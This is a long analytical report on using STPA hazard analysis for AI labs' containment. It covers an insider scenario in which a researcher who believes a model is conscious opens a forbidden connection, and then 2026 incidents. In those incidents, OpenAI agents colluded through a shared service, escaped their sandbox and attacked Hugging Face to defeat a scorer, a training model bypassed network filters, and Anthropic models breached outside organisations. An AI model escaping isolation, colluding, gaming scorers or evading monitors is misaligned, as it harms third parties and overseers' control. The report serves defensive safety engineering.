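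For the hazards that both methods identified, Sulaman and colleagues found STPA's causes more detailed and more varied than FMEA's, which sometimes went no further than a general software failure. They credit the prompts in the grid, which made the analyst consider missing, wrong and late signals each time. This independently supports the developers' claim, though some of the detail was repetition. A delayed signal is listed as a cause under 14 of the 22 hazards, usually without explaining what would delay it.

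FMEA, the older method, also handled software better than its critics suggest. Analysts have adapted it to cover software that behaves wrongly without breaking down, and in this study it found nearly as many software hazards as STPA did. Neither method found any human errors, probably because the driver has so little to do in this system. The comparison therefore leaves out the kind of cause that matters most for Koessler and Schuett's researcher.

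Each method had only one analyst, so the comparison can't separate the method's effect from the analyst's. The overlap still shows that a competent analysis with either method can miss a lot. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods complemented each other, and Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies not to rely on a single technique.

### Google's pilot and the trouble with hindsight

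The best-known evidence from a large software company comes from Google. Mylius reports that Falzone and Thomas described a pilot in 2021 in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They concluded that an analysis at the outset would likely have prevented at least four major incidents.

However, this conclusion depends on hindsight. Somebody who knows how an outage happened can recognise its cause in a long list, or unintentionally look harder in the right place. Before the outage, nothing would have distinguished that entry from the many others. Finding the cause would also not have prevented the outage unless a manager believed the warning and paid for a repair, and engineers finished it in time. Without a comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the same two engineers would have found the same defects in five months of FMEA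 or careful reading.

A later outage report shows both the appeal of STPA and the problem with judging it in hindsight. In December 2024, USENIX, an association for computing professionals, published Google's account of how its reliability engineers use STPA. The main example is a program that monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and lowers the quota of any service that consistently underuses it. In 2021, the program received a figure that greatly understated a critical service's usage. It calculated a new quota well below what the service needed and, as a precaution, delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object. But nobody received notice, and the cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

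STPA describes this sequence well. The program followed its rule correctly but relied on a false usage figure, and the engineers who could have stopped it received no feedback. According to the article, the false figure quickly stood out as a scenario when engineers analysed the program, because the figure came from several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic. The article doesn't establish that anyone had identified the scenario before the outage, and the calculation may have looked more suspicious in hindsight.

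Google's other claims in the article are stronger because they concern problems that engineers found before any outage. Google reports finding hundreds of scenarios through analyses that each took a matter of engineer-weeks, and says that teams fixed the problems with quick patches and longer projects. It is unclear how many of the scenarios would have happened, and the article contains no comparison with another method.

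A plausible reason for these results is that software developers usually design the path of commands thoughtfully but spend little or no time on the path of feedback, as Holthaus, the company's trainer, observes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*. Drawing both paths makes the gaps visible. In one analysis with a diagram of only four boxes, the team immediately noticed in step two, before anyone had written a loss scenario, that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions.

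A company could test the retrospective claim properly without much extra expense. It would lock away a finished STPA, have a second team analyze the same system with another method for the same number of hours, and wait a year. Someone who had worked on neither analysis would then check which of the year's incidents appeared in each. The company would have to exclude or separately count the problems it had already repaired, since a good analysis leads to repairs that prevent some of the incidents that would have confirmed it.

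### Why unexpected causes are hard to find

The grid in step three requires the analyst to consider four kinds of error for each command in the diagram. A command missing from the diagram has no row in the grid, so there is no blank cell for a reviewer to notice. An otherwise systematic analysis could miss the switch to manual braking in this way.

An AI company could make the same mistake with network isolation. Suppose its diagram shows the infrastructure team opening and closing connections but leaves out the cloud provider's support staff, who can also change the network's settings. The analyst can fill every cell for the infrastructure team, and the finished table will look complete. Somebody will notice the omission only if they know how the provider's support works or ask who else could open a connection.

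Step four is harder still, because the list of possible causes is endless. Thomas's four broad classes of scenario help analysts sort them. If an engineer opens a forbidden connection even though the information on the screen is correct, the case belongs in the class where the feedback is right and the decision is wrong. The analyst still has to work out why the engineer did it. The engineer might be in a hurry, have taken a bribe, or believe that the rule no longer applies. Koessler and Schuett's researcher, who believes the model is conscious, belongs in the same class, but an analyst who has never met or imagined such a person has no particular reason to write that scenario.

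Sulaman and colleagues consider it highly likely that two analysts who start from the same information will reach different conclusions, whichever method they use. The Stuttgart experiment can't show how large these differences are for STPA, because only one group applied it to each system.

Google's experience suggests that many differences begin with the control-structure diagram. Holthaus taught a two-day course on control structures alone and found that participants had great trouble choosing the right level of detail. A Google system may have millions of lines of code, but a typical diagram of one has only 10 to 15 boxes, so the analyst has to combine many parts in each box. The analyst can then easily overlook problems between parts in the same box. Participants needed practice and an experienced guide to get good at choosing the level of detail. Even after a later three-day workshop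 on the whole method, most participants did not try it on their own systems.

The number of scenarios also depends on when the analyst stops. Sulaman and colleagues describe a rule from earlier work on STPA that lets the analyst stop refining a cause after finding a measure that deals with it. For example, if every temporary exception to a network rule expires automatically, the analyst doesn't need to list every reason an engineer might forget to close one. The rule saves a lot of work, but it applies to one cause at a time, so the analyst can't use it to decide when the whole list is long enough.

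How many causes an STPA analysis finds often depends on its budget. *STPA for Program Management Burden or Boon* (2025) describes a small analysis of a programme that curates training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, which took roughly 50 hours of work. The presentation describes the result as accurate but "not exhaustive", as would be expected from that amount of work.

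The overlap between two independent lists of hazards gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed, the same way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. In the collision avoidance study, the FMEA analyst found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. If FMEA finds about half of all hazards, the 19 on its list imply a true total of about 38. The merged table has 30, so about eight hazards would be on neither list.

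This estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the two methods work independently. The true total is higher than the estimate if both analysts mostly found the obvious hazards, and lower if the methods direct attention to different places. Even so, an AI company would learn more from two small teams than from one large one, because it could compare their lists to estimate how many hazards both teams missed.

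### What is different about AI models

The systems in these comparisons behave much the same from one year to the next. A train's door controller changes only when engineers change it, and they can usually say what they changed. An AI company may replace its model several times a year, and each version can respond differently to the same request, so a control can stop working even if nobody has altered it.

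Much of the analysis still holds after a model upgrade. The losses stay the same, as do most of the hazards and the names of the people in charge. Judgments about scenarios are more likely to change, especially for those the analyst dismissed. Suppose an analyst rules out an attack on the company's own network because the current model can't find unknown software weaknesses. If the next version can, the scenario becomes urgent, but the finished table omits it. The analyst should therefore record each dismissed scenario with the limit on the model's abilities that justified dismissing it. The safety team can then check those limits before it approves an upgrade, without repeating the whole study.

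Developers also can't be sure that the reasoning a language model writes out is complete or that it produced the action, so several scenarios may fit the same behaviour equally well. If a model deletes the wrong files, it may have misread the folder's name, misunderstood the instruction, or treated the deletion as a step towards some other goal. Clearer folder names would help in the first case but not the last. AI companies have little experience to show which explanation is most likely, and some of that experience is with models they no longer use.

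A model may also adapt to its controls. Suppose a company trains a model to give answers that an automated monitor accepts. Some answers pass because they are harmless, and others because their wording keeps the monitor from recognising the harm. Training reinforces both kinds, so the monitor can become less reliable even if the model has no intention to deceive, and the monitor's reports will look better as this happens. Tests of the monitor done before the training no longer show how well it works.

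An analyst can include this in the control structure by drawing the monitor's verdicts as an input to training. The diagram then shows that the company uses the same signal to train the model and to judge it. A sensible constraint would be to keep at least one monitor out of training. But the analyst has to know how the company trains its models, because a diagram of only the finished product leaves out the loop.

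Defenders of STPA can reply that the method never assumed random failure. A model's errors depend on what people ask it, and an attacker will search for the requests that produce them, so an error rate from ordinary traffic doesn't reliably predict how the model will behave under attack. STPA doesn't need such a rate, because the analyst's task is to identify when a command would be dangerous and explain how the controller could come to give it then. This is possible even when the controlled process is new, opaque or hostile.

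The reply is a good reason to prefer STPA to a calculation from failure rates, but a weaker reason to prefer it to every older method, since fault trees and FMEA can also be used without probabilities. Koessler and Schuett list several attempts to apply both to AI, including fault trees for a takeover by a superintelligent system. They suspect that fault trees alone are too simplistic for catastrophic risks, though variations may be very useful. The reply also doesn't help the analyst think of the dangerous conditions, and an AI model can produce more unfamiliar ones than a brake can.

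### Language models as analysts

Filling in hundreds of cells is tedious, and imagining causes takes wide knowledge, so researchers have tried giving both jobs to language models. An early paper, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), used ChatGPT to analyse a car's automatic emergency brake and a system that adjusts electricity demand, and compared ChatGPT's answers with human experts' published analyses.

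The researchers tried three ways of dividing the work between the experts and ChatGPT, from a single request for a complete analysis to repeated exchanges between them. ChatGPT was too unreliable to work alone. With more exchanges, the experts and ChatGPT together sometimes seemed to do better than the experts alone. General advice on writing prompts made no significant difference. Instructions specific to STPA made the answers more relevant, but also more cautious and less comprehensive, so such instructions are a poor choice for anyone looking for unexpected causes.

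The human results set a fairly low standard. The published analysis lists four unsafe control actions for the brake command. One is that braking "too long or too short causes a hazard", which lacks the context that Leveson and Thomas's rules require. Qi and colleagues compared only unsafe control actions, because the published analysis of the emergency brake went no further, so their study doesn't test whether a language model can find causes. It also used models from 2023, which are far behind those that analysts can use now.

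Carlucci and colleagues did use a model for causes in 2026, but their condensed list left out the employee who deliberately helps the AI.

In July 2026, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* presented a tool that keeps a language model from accidentally skipping entries in a long table of possible unsafe control actions. The model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary software then creates an entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill in each entry or justify leaving it empty.

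This guarantee covers the same things that the grid covers for a human analyst. If the model leaves a controller out of the diagram, the software creates no slots for it. The tool automates the most systematic part of STPA, up to the safety constraints, but people still have to develop the loss scenarios, which are the most open-ended part.

The researchers then applied STPA to tools of this kind, since an engineer who relies on a faulty analysis may build a dangerous product. The controllers in this second analysis include the language model, the software that checks its answers, and the engineer who can override those checks. The hazards include:

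- a report that goes out while the software is still flagging errors
- a record that attributes an analysis to the wrong version of the model
- a system description that someone has altered to steer the result

They used these hazards to derive eight rules for operating the tool, such as keeping a log of every request to the model. Another 21 rules govern what the model writes. For example, it must not invent safety standards, and the constraints it writes must be measurable. On 20 test prompts designed to provoke bad answers, the 21 rules raised the average safety score by 79%, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect.

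The tool's thoroughness depended heavily on the models it used. When it analysed its own design with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, the results reflected all eight operating rules and 18 of the other 21. With a weaker pair of models, they reflected three of the eight and 12 of the 21. The researchers wrote the rules and searched the output for matching words, so the test measures agreement with their own list rather than with the true set of hazards. The word search also agreed only modestly with a language model that judged the same output (0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

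In an early trial, adding rules seemed to produce full coverage of the hazards, but the improvement disappeared when the trial was repeated under fixed settings. The version without rules listed the most hazards about the tool itself. A company that ran such a tool once and liked the result could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

An estimate of missing hazards requires independent lists, and running several models on the same system may not produce them. Developers train the models on much of the same text, so the models may share blind spots. The overlap between their lists is also hard to measure. The tool's first method compared the labels on the entries, so it showed total disagreement when two models had only named the same controller differently. Its replacement compares the words in each entry, but still measures agreement 43 to 61 percentage points lower than a method that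 compares meanings. Two lists can therefore look almost independent when they contain largely the same hazards, so someone who understands the system has to read both before counting what they share.

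## When staff come to believe that a model is conscious

So far, the researcher who secretly connects a model to the internet has mainly been an example of a cause that analysts leave out. Koessler and Schuett describe this person in one parenthesis, as someone who over many interactions becomes "falsely and secretly convinced" that the model is conscious, and who wants to "liberate" it. They don't estimate how likely this is.

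### The researcher as a loss scenario

Suppose the researcher works at the invented company from the worked analysis, where one hazard is that an internal model has a network connection outside the permitted list. The researcher has run experiments on the same model for eight months and can change the network settings for those experiments. The unsafe control action is that the researcher opens an unlisted connection while the model is running. It takes four conditions to explain it:

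- The researcher's process model has changed.
- The researcher's goal has changed.
- The researcher can open the connection alone.
- Nobody receives feedback that would reveal the new belief or the new goal.

The researcher used to think of the model as a program under test and now thinks of it as someone in confinement. Their beliefs about the network are still accurate. They know that the company forbids the connection and roughly what the model could do with it. A display of open connections would have helped the engineers who lost track of one, but it would not correct the researcher's view of the model.

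A researcher who believes the model is conscious would also have to conclude, before opening a connection, that isolation harms the model, that going online would help it, and that helping it matters more than the rule. These conclusions change the researcher's control algorithm. Someone with the same belief might instead ask the company to stop certain experiments, or might want stricter isolation so that nobody could steal the model and mistreat it.

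Some of the missing feedback is about the researcher. Their manager is also a controller, whose process model of the researcher is based on a background check at hiring and the quality of their work since. Both may look as good as ever. The connection log records the change, but it shows an authorised employee using a valid credential, as most entries do.

The belief probably comes from the model's own answers. The researcher needs those answers as feedback to do the job, so the company can't cut them off without ending the research.

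A review of the equipment would find nothing wrong. The firewall applies its rules, the credential is genuine, and a test program run the day before the researcher changes the rule fails to get out of the sandbox. An FMEA of the firewall and the logging software would probably miss the problem because neither has broken down. A review of human error that looked for slips, fatigue and misread displays could also miss it, because the researcher does what they intend. A programme for catching disloyal staff may concentrate on debts, grievances and contacts with competitors, but the researcher may have none of these and may strongly believe that opening the connection is right.

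### How many people think models are conscious

Of the four conditions, the change of belief has the most evidence, though most of that evidence concerns the public. An early study, *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024), found that a majority of people in the United States were willing to attribute some possibility of consciousness to language models. That majority includes people who think consciousness very unlikely but won't rule it out.

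Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that, in the same study, people who used tools like ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to them. If frequent use causes the belief, this would be worrying for a company whose staff talk to models all day. But people who already attribute consciousness to the tools may enjoy using them more. A single survey can't separate these explanations, or show how a person changes over months, as the researcher in the scenario does. The University of Waterloo's summary of the study lists variation within the same people over time as a question for future research.

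*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers who had published at leading venues, a group closer to the staff discussed here, and 825 adults chosen to represent the US population. The survey asked about "subjective experience", the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view, which covers the usual definitions of consciousness. The forecasts below come from the respondents asked about fixed dates.

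| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI systems had subjective experience in 2024, median | 1% | 5% |
| The same, mean | 12% | 16% |
| Chance that they will have it by 2034, median | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that they will have it by 2100, median | 70% | 60% |
| Confidence needed before giving a system some moral consideration, median | 65% | 67% |

The difference between the researchers' median and mean matters because the danger comes from an unusual employee, not a typical one. At least half answered 1% or less, so for the mean to reach 12%, the other half must have averaged about 24%. Most researchers thought a conscious model very unlikely in 2024, but some took the possibility quite seriously.

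Dreksler and colleagues also asked how people should treat an AI system if respondents were confident it had subjective experience. Both groups gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights, and "computing rights" such as access to energy and self-development. Among the researchers, 35% favoured computing rights. Strong majorities thought such a system should be held accountable for its actions. These were opinions about policy, and respondents did not say whether they would break an employer's rules to help a model.

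The survey is more than two years old, and the models have changed a great deal since. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), an overview of the field, describes how the public is increasingly ready to see consciousness in current technology while the science remains uncertain. A survey of staff who hold network rights at AI companies would be more useful than another survey of the public.

Survey answers may also overstate belief. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people can say a chatbot is conscious without thinking so. They can also imply it, for example by remarking that "it cares". The paper distinguishes private attributions from public ones, such as Reddit posts. A company that tried to detect the belief by reading staff messages would therefore flag many people who only talk as if models were conscious, and would miss a convinced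 researcher who said nothing.

Some kinds of output make the belief more likely. An earlier survey, summarised in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, found that displays of self-reflection and emotion did more than apparent knowledge to make a model seem conscious. The same cue could make a model seem more conscious to one person and less conscious to another. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* lists remarks like "I might be wrong" among the phrases that increase the impression. Developers have good reasons to want a model to admit uncertainty, so they can't simply train it to avoid all these cues.

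Belief in a model's feelings is also different from trust in what it says. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice. They also rated its capacity for conscious experience and for 20 mental states, ten related to intelligence, such as planning, and ten related to experience, such as fear. *The Embodied Hijack*, which reviews the experiment, reports that attributions of experience did not predict trust in the same way as judgments of intelligence. An employee who doubts a model's answers every day could therefore still feel sorry for it.

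The belief is plausible, then, and probably not very rare in its weaker forms. But the fact that some of the public hold it doesn't show that vetted staff would act on it, since staff know more about how models work and could lose their careers by opening a forbidden connection.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, came to believe that his company's model was conscious, and he acted on that belief. In the autumn of 2021 he began talking to LaMDA, an unreleased Google system for building chatbots, to test it for discriminatory language. Tiku (2022) reported in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that Lemoine noticed LaMDA talking about its rights and personhood and pressed further. He exchanged thousands of messages with it, according to CNN (2022).

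In April 2022 Lemoine shared a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" with top executives. A vice president and the head of Responsible Innovation looked into his claims and dismissed them. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. On 6 June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy and cut off his account. Just before he lost access, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 people that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to take care of it, but nobody replied. He then went to the press and published a transcript, and in July Google fired him for violating its employment and data security policies.

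Lemoine acted largely in the open. He took his concerns to management, then to colleagues and the public, under his own name. In Mind Matters News' *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?* (2024), he said he released a transcript marked confidential because creating intelligent entities is "no longer a private decision". None of these accounts describes him connecting LaMDA to another system, copying it or removing a restriction.

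He did give outsiders access to the model. He invited the lawyer to his house to talk to LaMDA, and Tiku had two sessions with it there. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) quotes Lemoine as insisting that the idea was not his: "LaMDA asked me to get an attorney for it." By his own account, he went outside the company because he thought the model had asked him to. This is the part of the case most like the scenario, although a conversation with a lawyer gives a model far less reach than an internet connection would.

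Tiku's visit also suggests how such a belief can sustain itself. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, the answer was no. Lemoine said LaMDA had acted like the robot Tiku seemed to want because Tiku had never treated it like a person. Tiku tried again, following his advice on phrasing, and the conversation flowed. If a model's answers about itself depend that much on how people ask, a researcher who already believes it is conscious will keep getting confirmation and can explain away any answer that doesn't fit.

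Google had the feedback that the company in the scenario lacks. Its executives knew what Lemoine believed, and he kept his account for at least five weeks after he sent them the document. This wasn't necessarily a mistake. If Google had closed his account as soon as he raised the subject, the next employee with the same worry would have had a reason to keep quiet.

This case cannot give a reliable rate at which staff come to believe that a model is conscious. Google said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022). But that figure counts only people who spoke up, and it concerns a model from 2022. Lemoine was also unusual in being an ordained mystic priest. He told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion in that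 capacity, before trying to prove it by experiment, but his technical training still did not prevent the belief.

None of these surveys, experiments and news reports documents an employee who secretly gave a model network access for the model's sake. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the researchers and reporters were not looking for such cases and a company that discovered one might not announce it.

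### How far a model can persuade

Lemoine seems to have formed his belief without LaMDA planning to persuade him. A model that tried to persuade its overseers would make the scenario more likely, and there is now good evidence that models can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

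The AI systems changed opinions more than any group of people they competed with did. They beat randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, by 4.6. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

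The AI's advantage apparently came from the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 in a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to the length and speed of a human typist, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since the number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

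This is strong evidence about short conversations on public policy. The researcher's situation differs in several ways, some of which make persuasion easier and others harder.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again months later. Among those who answered about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Talking to the same model every day might renew its influence on a researcher, but the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The effect also may not need to last, since opening a connection, like donating, takes only a moment.

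But the stakes were a pound at most, whereas an employee who opens a forbidden connection risks dismissal and perhaps prosecution. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade mostly by supplying information, while the cues that make a model seem conscious are largely emotional and self-reflective. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among people who knew relatively more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). But even the better-informed participants weren't security engineers deciding whether to break a rule they understood.

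The results make employees' own judgment look like a weaker safeguard. A company shouldn't assume that an intelligent and well-prepared employee will see through a model's bad argument, particularly if the employee has to judge dozens of claims in a few minutes.

### One insider against three barriers

Each step in the scenario is possible, but the later ones look unlikely. The researcher has to form a new goal because of the new belief, put that goal ahead of their job, and have the right permissions. An analyst might reasonably ask whether such an improbable scenario deserves attention when the company has several barriers in place.

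It may, because one person can remove several barriers at once. Suppose that a firewall, a program that checks destinations, and an automatic cut-off separate an internal model from the internet. Over the course of a project, they fail independently 1%, 5% and 10% of the time. The chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00005,

which is 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance that someone who can lift all three barriers decides to do so. That is one in 1,000, twenty times larger than the chance that the barriers fail by themselves.

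Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently. If one administrator's account controls them all, they can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The invented figures also show which improvements are worth making.

| Change | Chance that the model gets online |
|---|---|
| None | 0.105% |
| Each barrier fails half as often | 0.101% |
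| The insider is half as likely to act | 0.055% |
| A second person must approve, and wrongly agrees 10% of the time | 0.015% |

Making all three barriers twice as reliable hardly changes the total chance. Requiring a second approval cuts it to a seventh if the second person judges independently. But if the two approvers work with the same model and have come to share a view of it, the second might agree half the time, and the chance would go back up to 0.055%.

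Nobody knows the real probability that an employee will do this, and 0.1% may be far too high for any one person. But if 20 employees can each lift all three barriers, and each has a one in 20,000 chance of doing so, the combined chance is again about 0.1%. A company can count how many employees could act alone, even though it can't measure what they will come to believe. Reducing that number from 20 to five would remove three quarters of the risk, and nobody would need to estimate the risk first.

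### If the belief were true

Koessler and Schuett describe the researcher as "falsely" convinced that the model is conscious. But whether a model could be conscious is an open question, and a company could make a serious mistake either way. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people may attribute too much experience to AI systems or too little. If a model can suffer and its developer denies it, the developer may cause suffering on a large scale, since it can run many copies of the model at once.

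Both groups in their survey gave a median chance of 60% that people could tell if an AI system had subjective experience. Some philosophers and scientists argue that a realistic possibility is already enough to justify precautions, and Anthropic has begun to assess the welfare of its models. Microsoft's head of AI has called that kind of research "premature, and frankly dangerous". An STPA can't settle this dispute and doesn't need it to be settled.

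The hazard is the same without the word "falsely" in the example. An internal model still has a connection that the company has not approved and does not know about, and a conscious model could damage other people's computers just as an unconscious one could. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public and 46% of the AI researchers thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, though these are only opinions.

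The connection also might not benefit the model. Someone could find the model online, copy it and use the copies however they liked, with no company or regulator able to intervene. A researcher acting in secret can't ask anyone else whether this is better for the model than isolation. They may also be wrong about what the model wants, since its stated wishes could depend on how they asked.

An employee who reports a belief that a model is suffering gives the company information it may need. But anyone who secretly acts on that belief alone decides for everyone the model could affect, on evidence nobody else has examined. That would be wrong even if the model turned out to be conscious, except perhaps in an extreme case where the company was knowingly cruel and every other route had failed. Lemoine argued that Google should not decide such questions by itself, and the same argument applies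 with more force to a single researcher.

### Constraints on access and a way to object

An analyst can now write constraints against the four conditions, and these should hold whatever anyone believes. The company can't forbid a belief, and trying would be a bad idea. Asking staff whether they think models might be conscious would penalise honest answers to a reasonable question and teach other staff to hide their views.

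| Constraint | What it changes | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve any connection outside the permitted list | Nobody can open one alone | Both accept the same explanation from the model |
| Staff who experiment on a model must not hold rights over the barriers around it | The people most exposed to the model can't lift its restrictions | A manager grants a temporary exception, which becomes permanent |
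| Every change to a barrier must appear in a log that its author can't edit, and someone else must check it | The company learns of a change it did not approve | The checker treats the entry as routine |
| Staff must be able to raise concerns about a model's welfare with someone who has the power to act | An employee has an alternative to acting in secret | The employee expects to be mocked or dismissed |

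To make two-person approval worthwhile, the second approver should be someone who isn't working with the same model, and should read the researcher's written reason instead of discussing the request with the model. This takes time, so the company should require two people only for opening a connection. One person must be able to close a connection or stop a run, or the rule would cause the kind of procedural delay that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

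The company should also separate administrative rights, because two approvers provide little protection if either can log in to the firewall as an administrator and skip the approval. The software must refuse a change that lacks two approvals, and no single account should control all three barriers. This may be hard in a small research team, where the people who understand the experiment are also the ones who know how to configure its network. The company could then give the network rights to another team and accept that some experiments will be delayed.

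A log records what someone did but not why, so it can't reveal the researcher's change of belief. The company can still detect the connection by comparing each logged change with the list of approvals, and can automatically close any connection that has no match. Someone who reviewed the log only once a week would find the connection days too late. The log must also be outside the researcher's control, since someone prepared to open a secret connection might delete the record of it.

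The channel for welfare concerns needs more than an email address. Lemoine had access to executives, and Google says it reviewed his claims extensively, but he says a vice president laughed at him. An employee who expects ridicule is less likely to come forward. The company could name a person outside the employee's line of management, set a deadline for a written answer with reasons, and give that person the power to pause an experiment while they investigate. They would also need competent advice, which could come from a small panel of technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists, and specialists in AI ethics. Such a panel would probably have some credibility with staff, because Dreksler and colleagues found that both AI researchers and the public put the most weight on these groups.

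Such a channel will not stop everyone. Someone who is certain that a model is suffering, and that the company profits from it, may see a panel appointed by the company as part of the problem. Adding an outside member to the panel might help, as might letting staff take the matter to a regulator without being punished.

The company must also decide how to treat an employee who reports a welfare concern. Managers will be tempted to remove that person's access as a precaution. If they do, colleagues will learn that people who raise such concerns lose their work, and the next person may say nothing. The company should therefore put the constraints on access in place beforehand. If no employee can open the connection alone, the company can listen to someone who believes the model is conscious without having to treat them as a threat.

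## Isolation failures in 2026 and what companies do now

AI models got past their network restrictions several times in 2026. In three well-documented cases, nobody set out to free a model by connecting it to the internet. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company while trying to pass a test. Anthropic's models breached three organisations because of a misunderstanding about a test environment. In September, an OpenAI model in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the company's filters. The dates made public so far show who could have stopped each incident and roughly what they knew.

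### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. One of them was an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have and relied on a sandbox to contain the models. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared service.

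According to OpenAI's August technical report, the trouble began during training in May. Some agents had tasks they could not complete without files from the internet, and they began leaving notes for one another on the shared service. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed around that time.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders investigated again and found that agents had gained administrator rights. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July.

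Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and downloaded private code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that their own agents were responsible, and they began to contain the agents on 20 July.

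The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and they were trying to defeat that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built one. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

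Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Earlier training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent assigned to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it instead and was rewarded. Probing of this kind became more common as training went on.

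### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. A model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation in six of them, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. Four of the six affected the same organisation.

The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models had no barrier to break through. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security firm, adds that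 in incidents of this kind the testers had told the models they were in a simulation. A model that mistakes a real company for a practice target can do serious damage while following its instructions.

The incidents took place between April and July, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The earliest therefore went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic found it only after another company's incident prompted a search. A routine spot check would probably have missed all six, because someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

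### The training run of 20 September

By September, OpenAI had tightened the network controls around its research. A model in training still got past them, according to the company's account quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The model had to work out who wrote a blog post using an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested the network for other routes, found a gap in the filtering, and got a public chatbot to tell it the capital of France. It then sent 18 more questions the same way.

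The questions themselves probably did little harm. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* gives unusually exact timings. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the contact after about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and OpenAI said this caused confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

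OpenAI then found that other agents had reached outside services by the same kind of route. The monitor had rated some of these cases as less severe than OpenAI expected. Some alerts had also led to the wrong conclusion that the agent's attempt had failed. The agent had not obtained the information it wanted, but its requests had already left the sandbox.

Training had penalised this behaviour throughout. OpenAI abandoned the model and paused the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

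### The incidents in STPA terms
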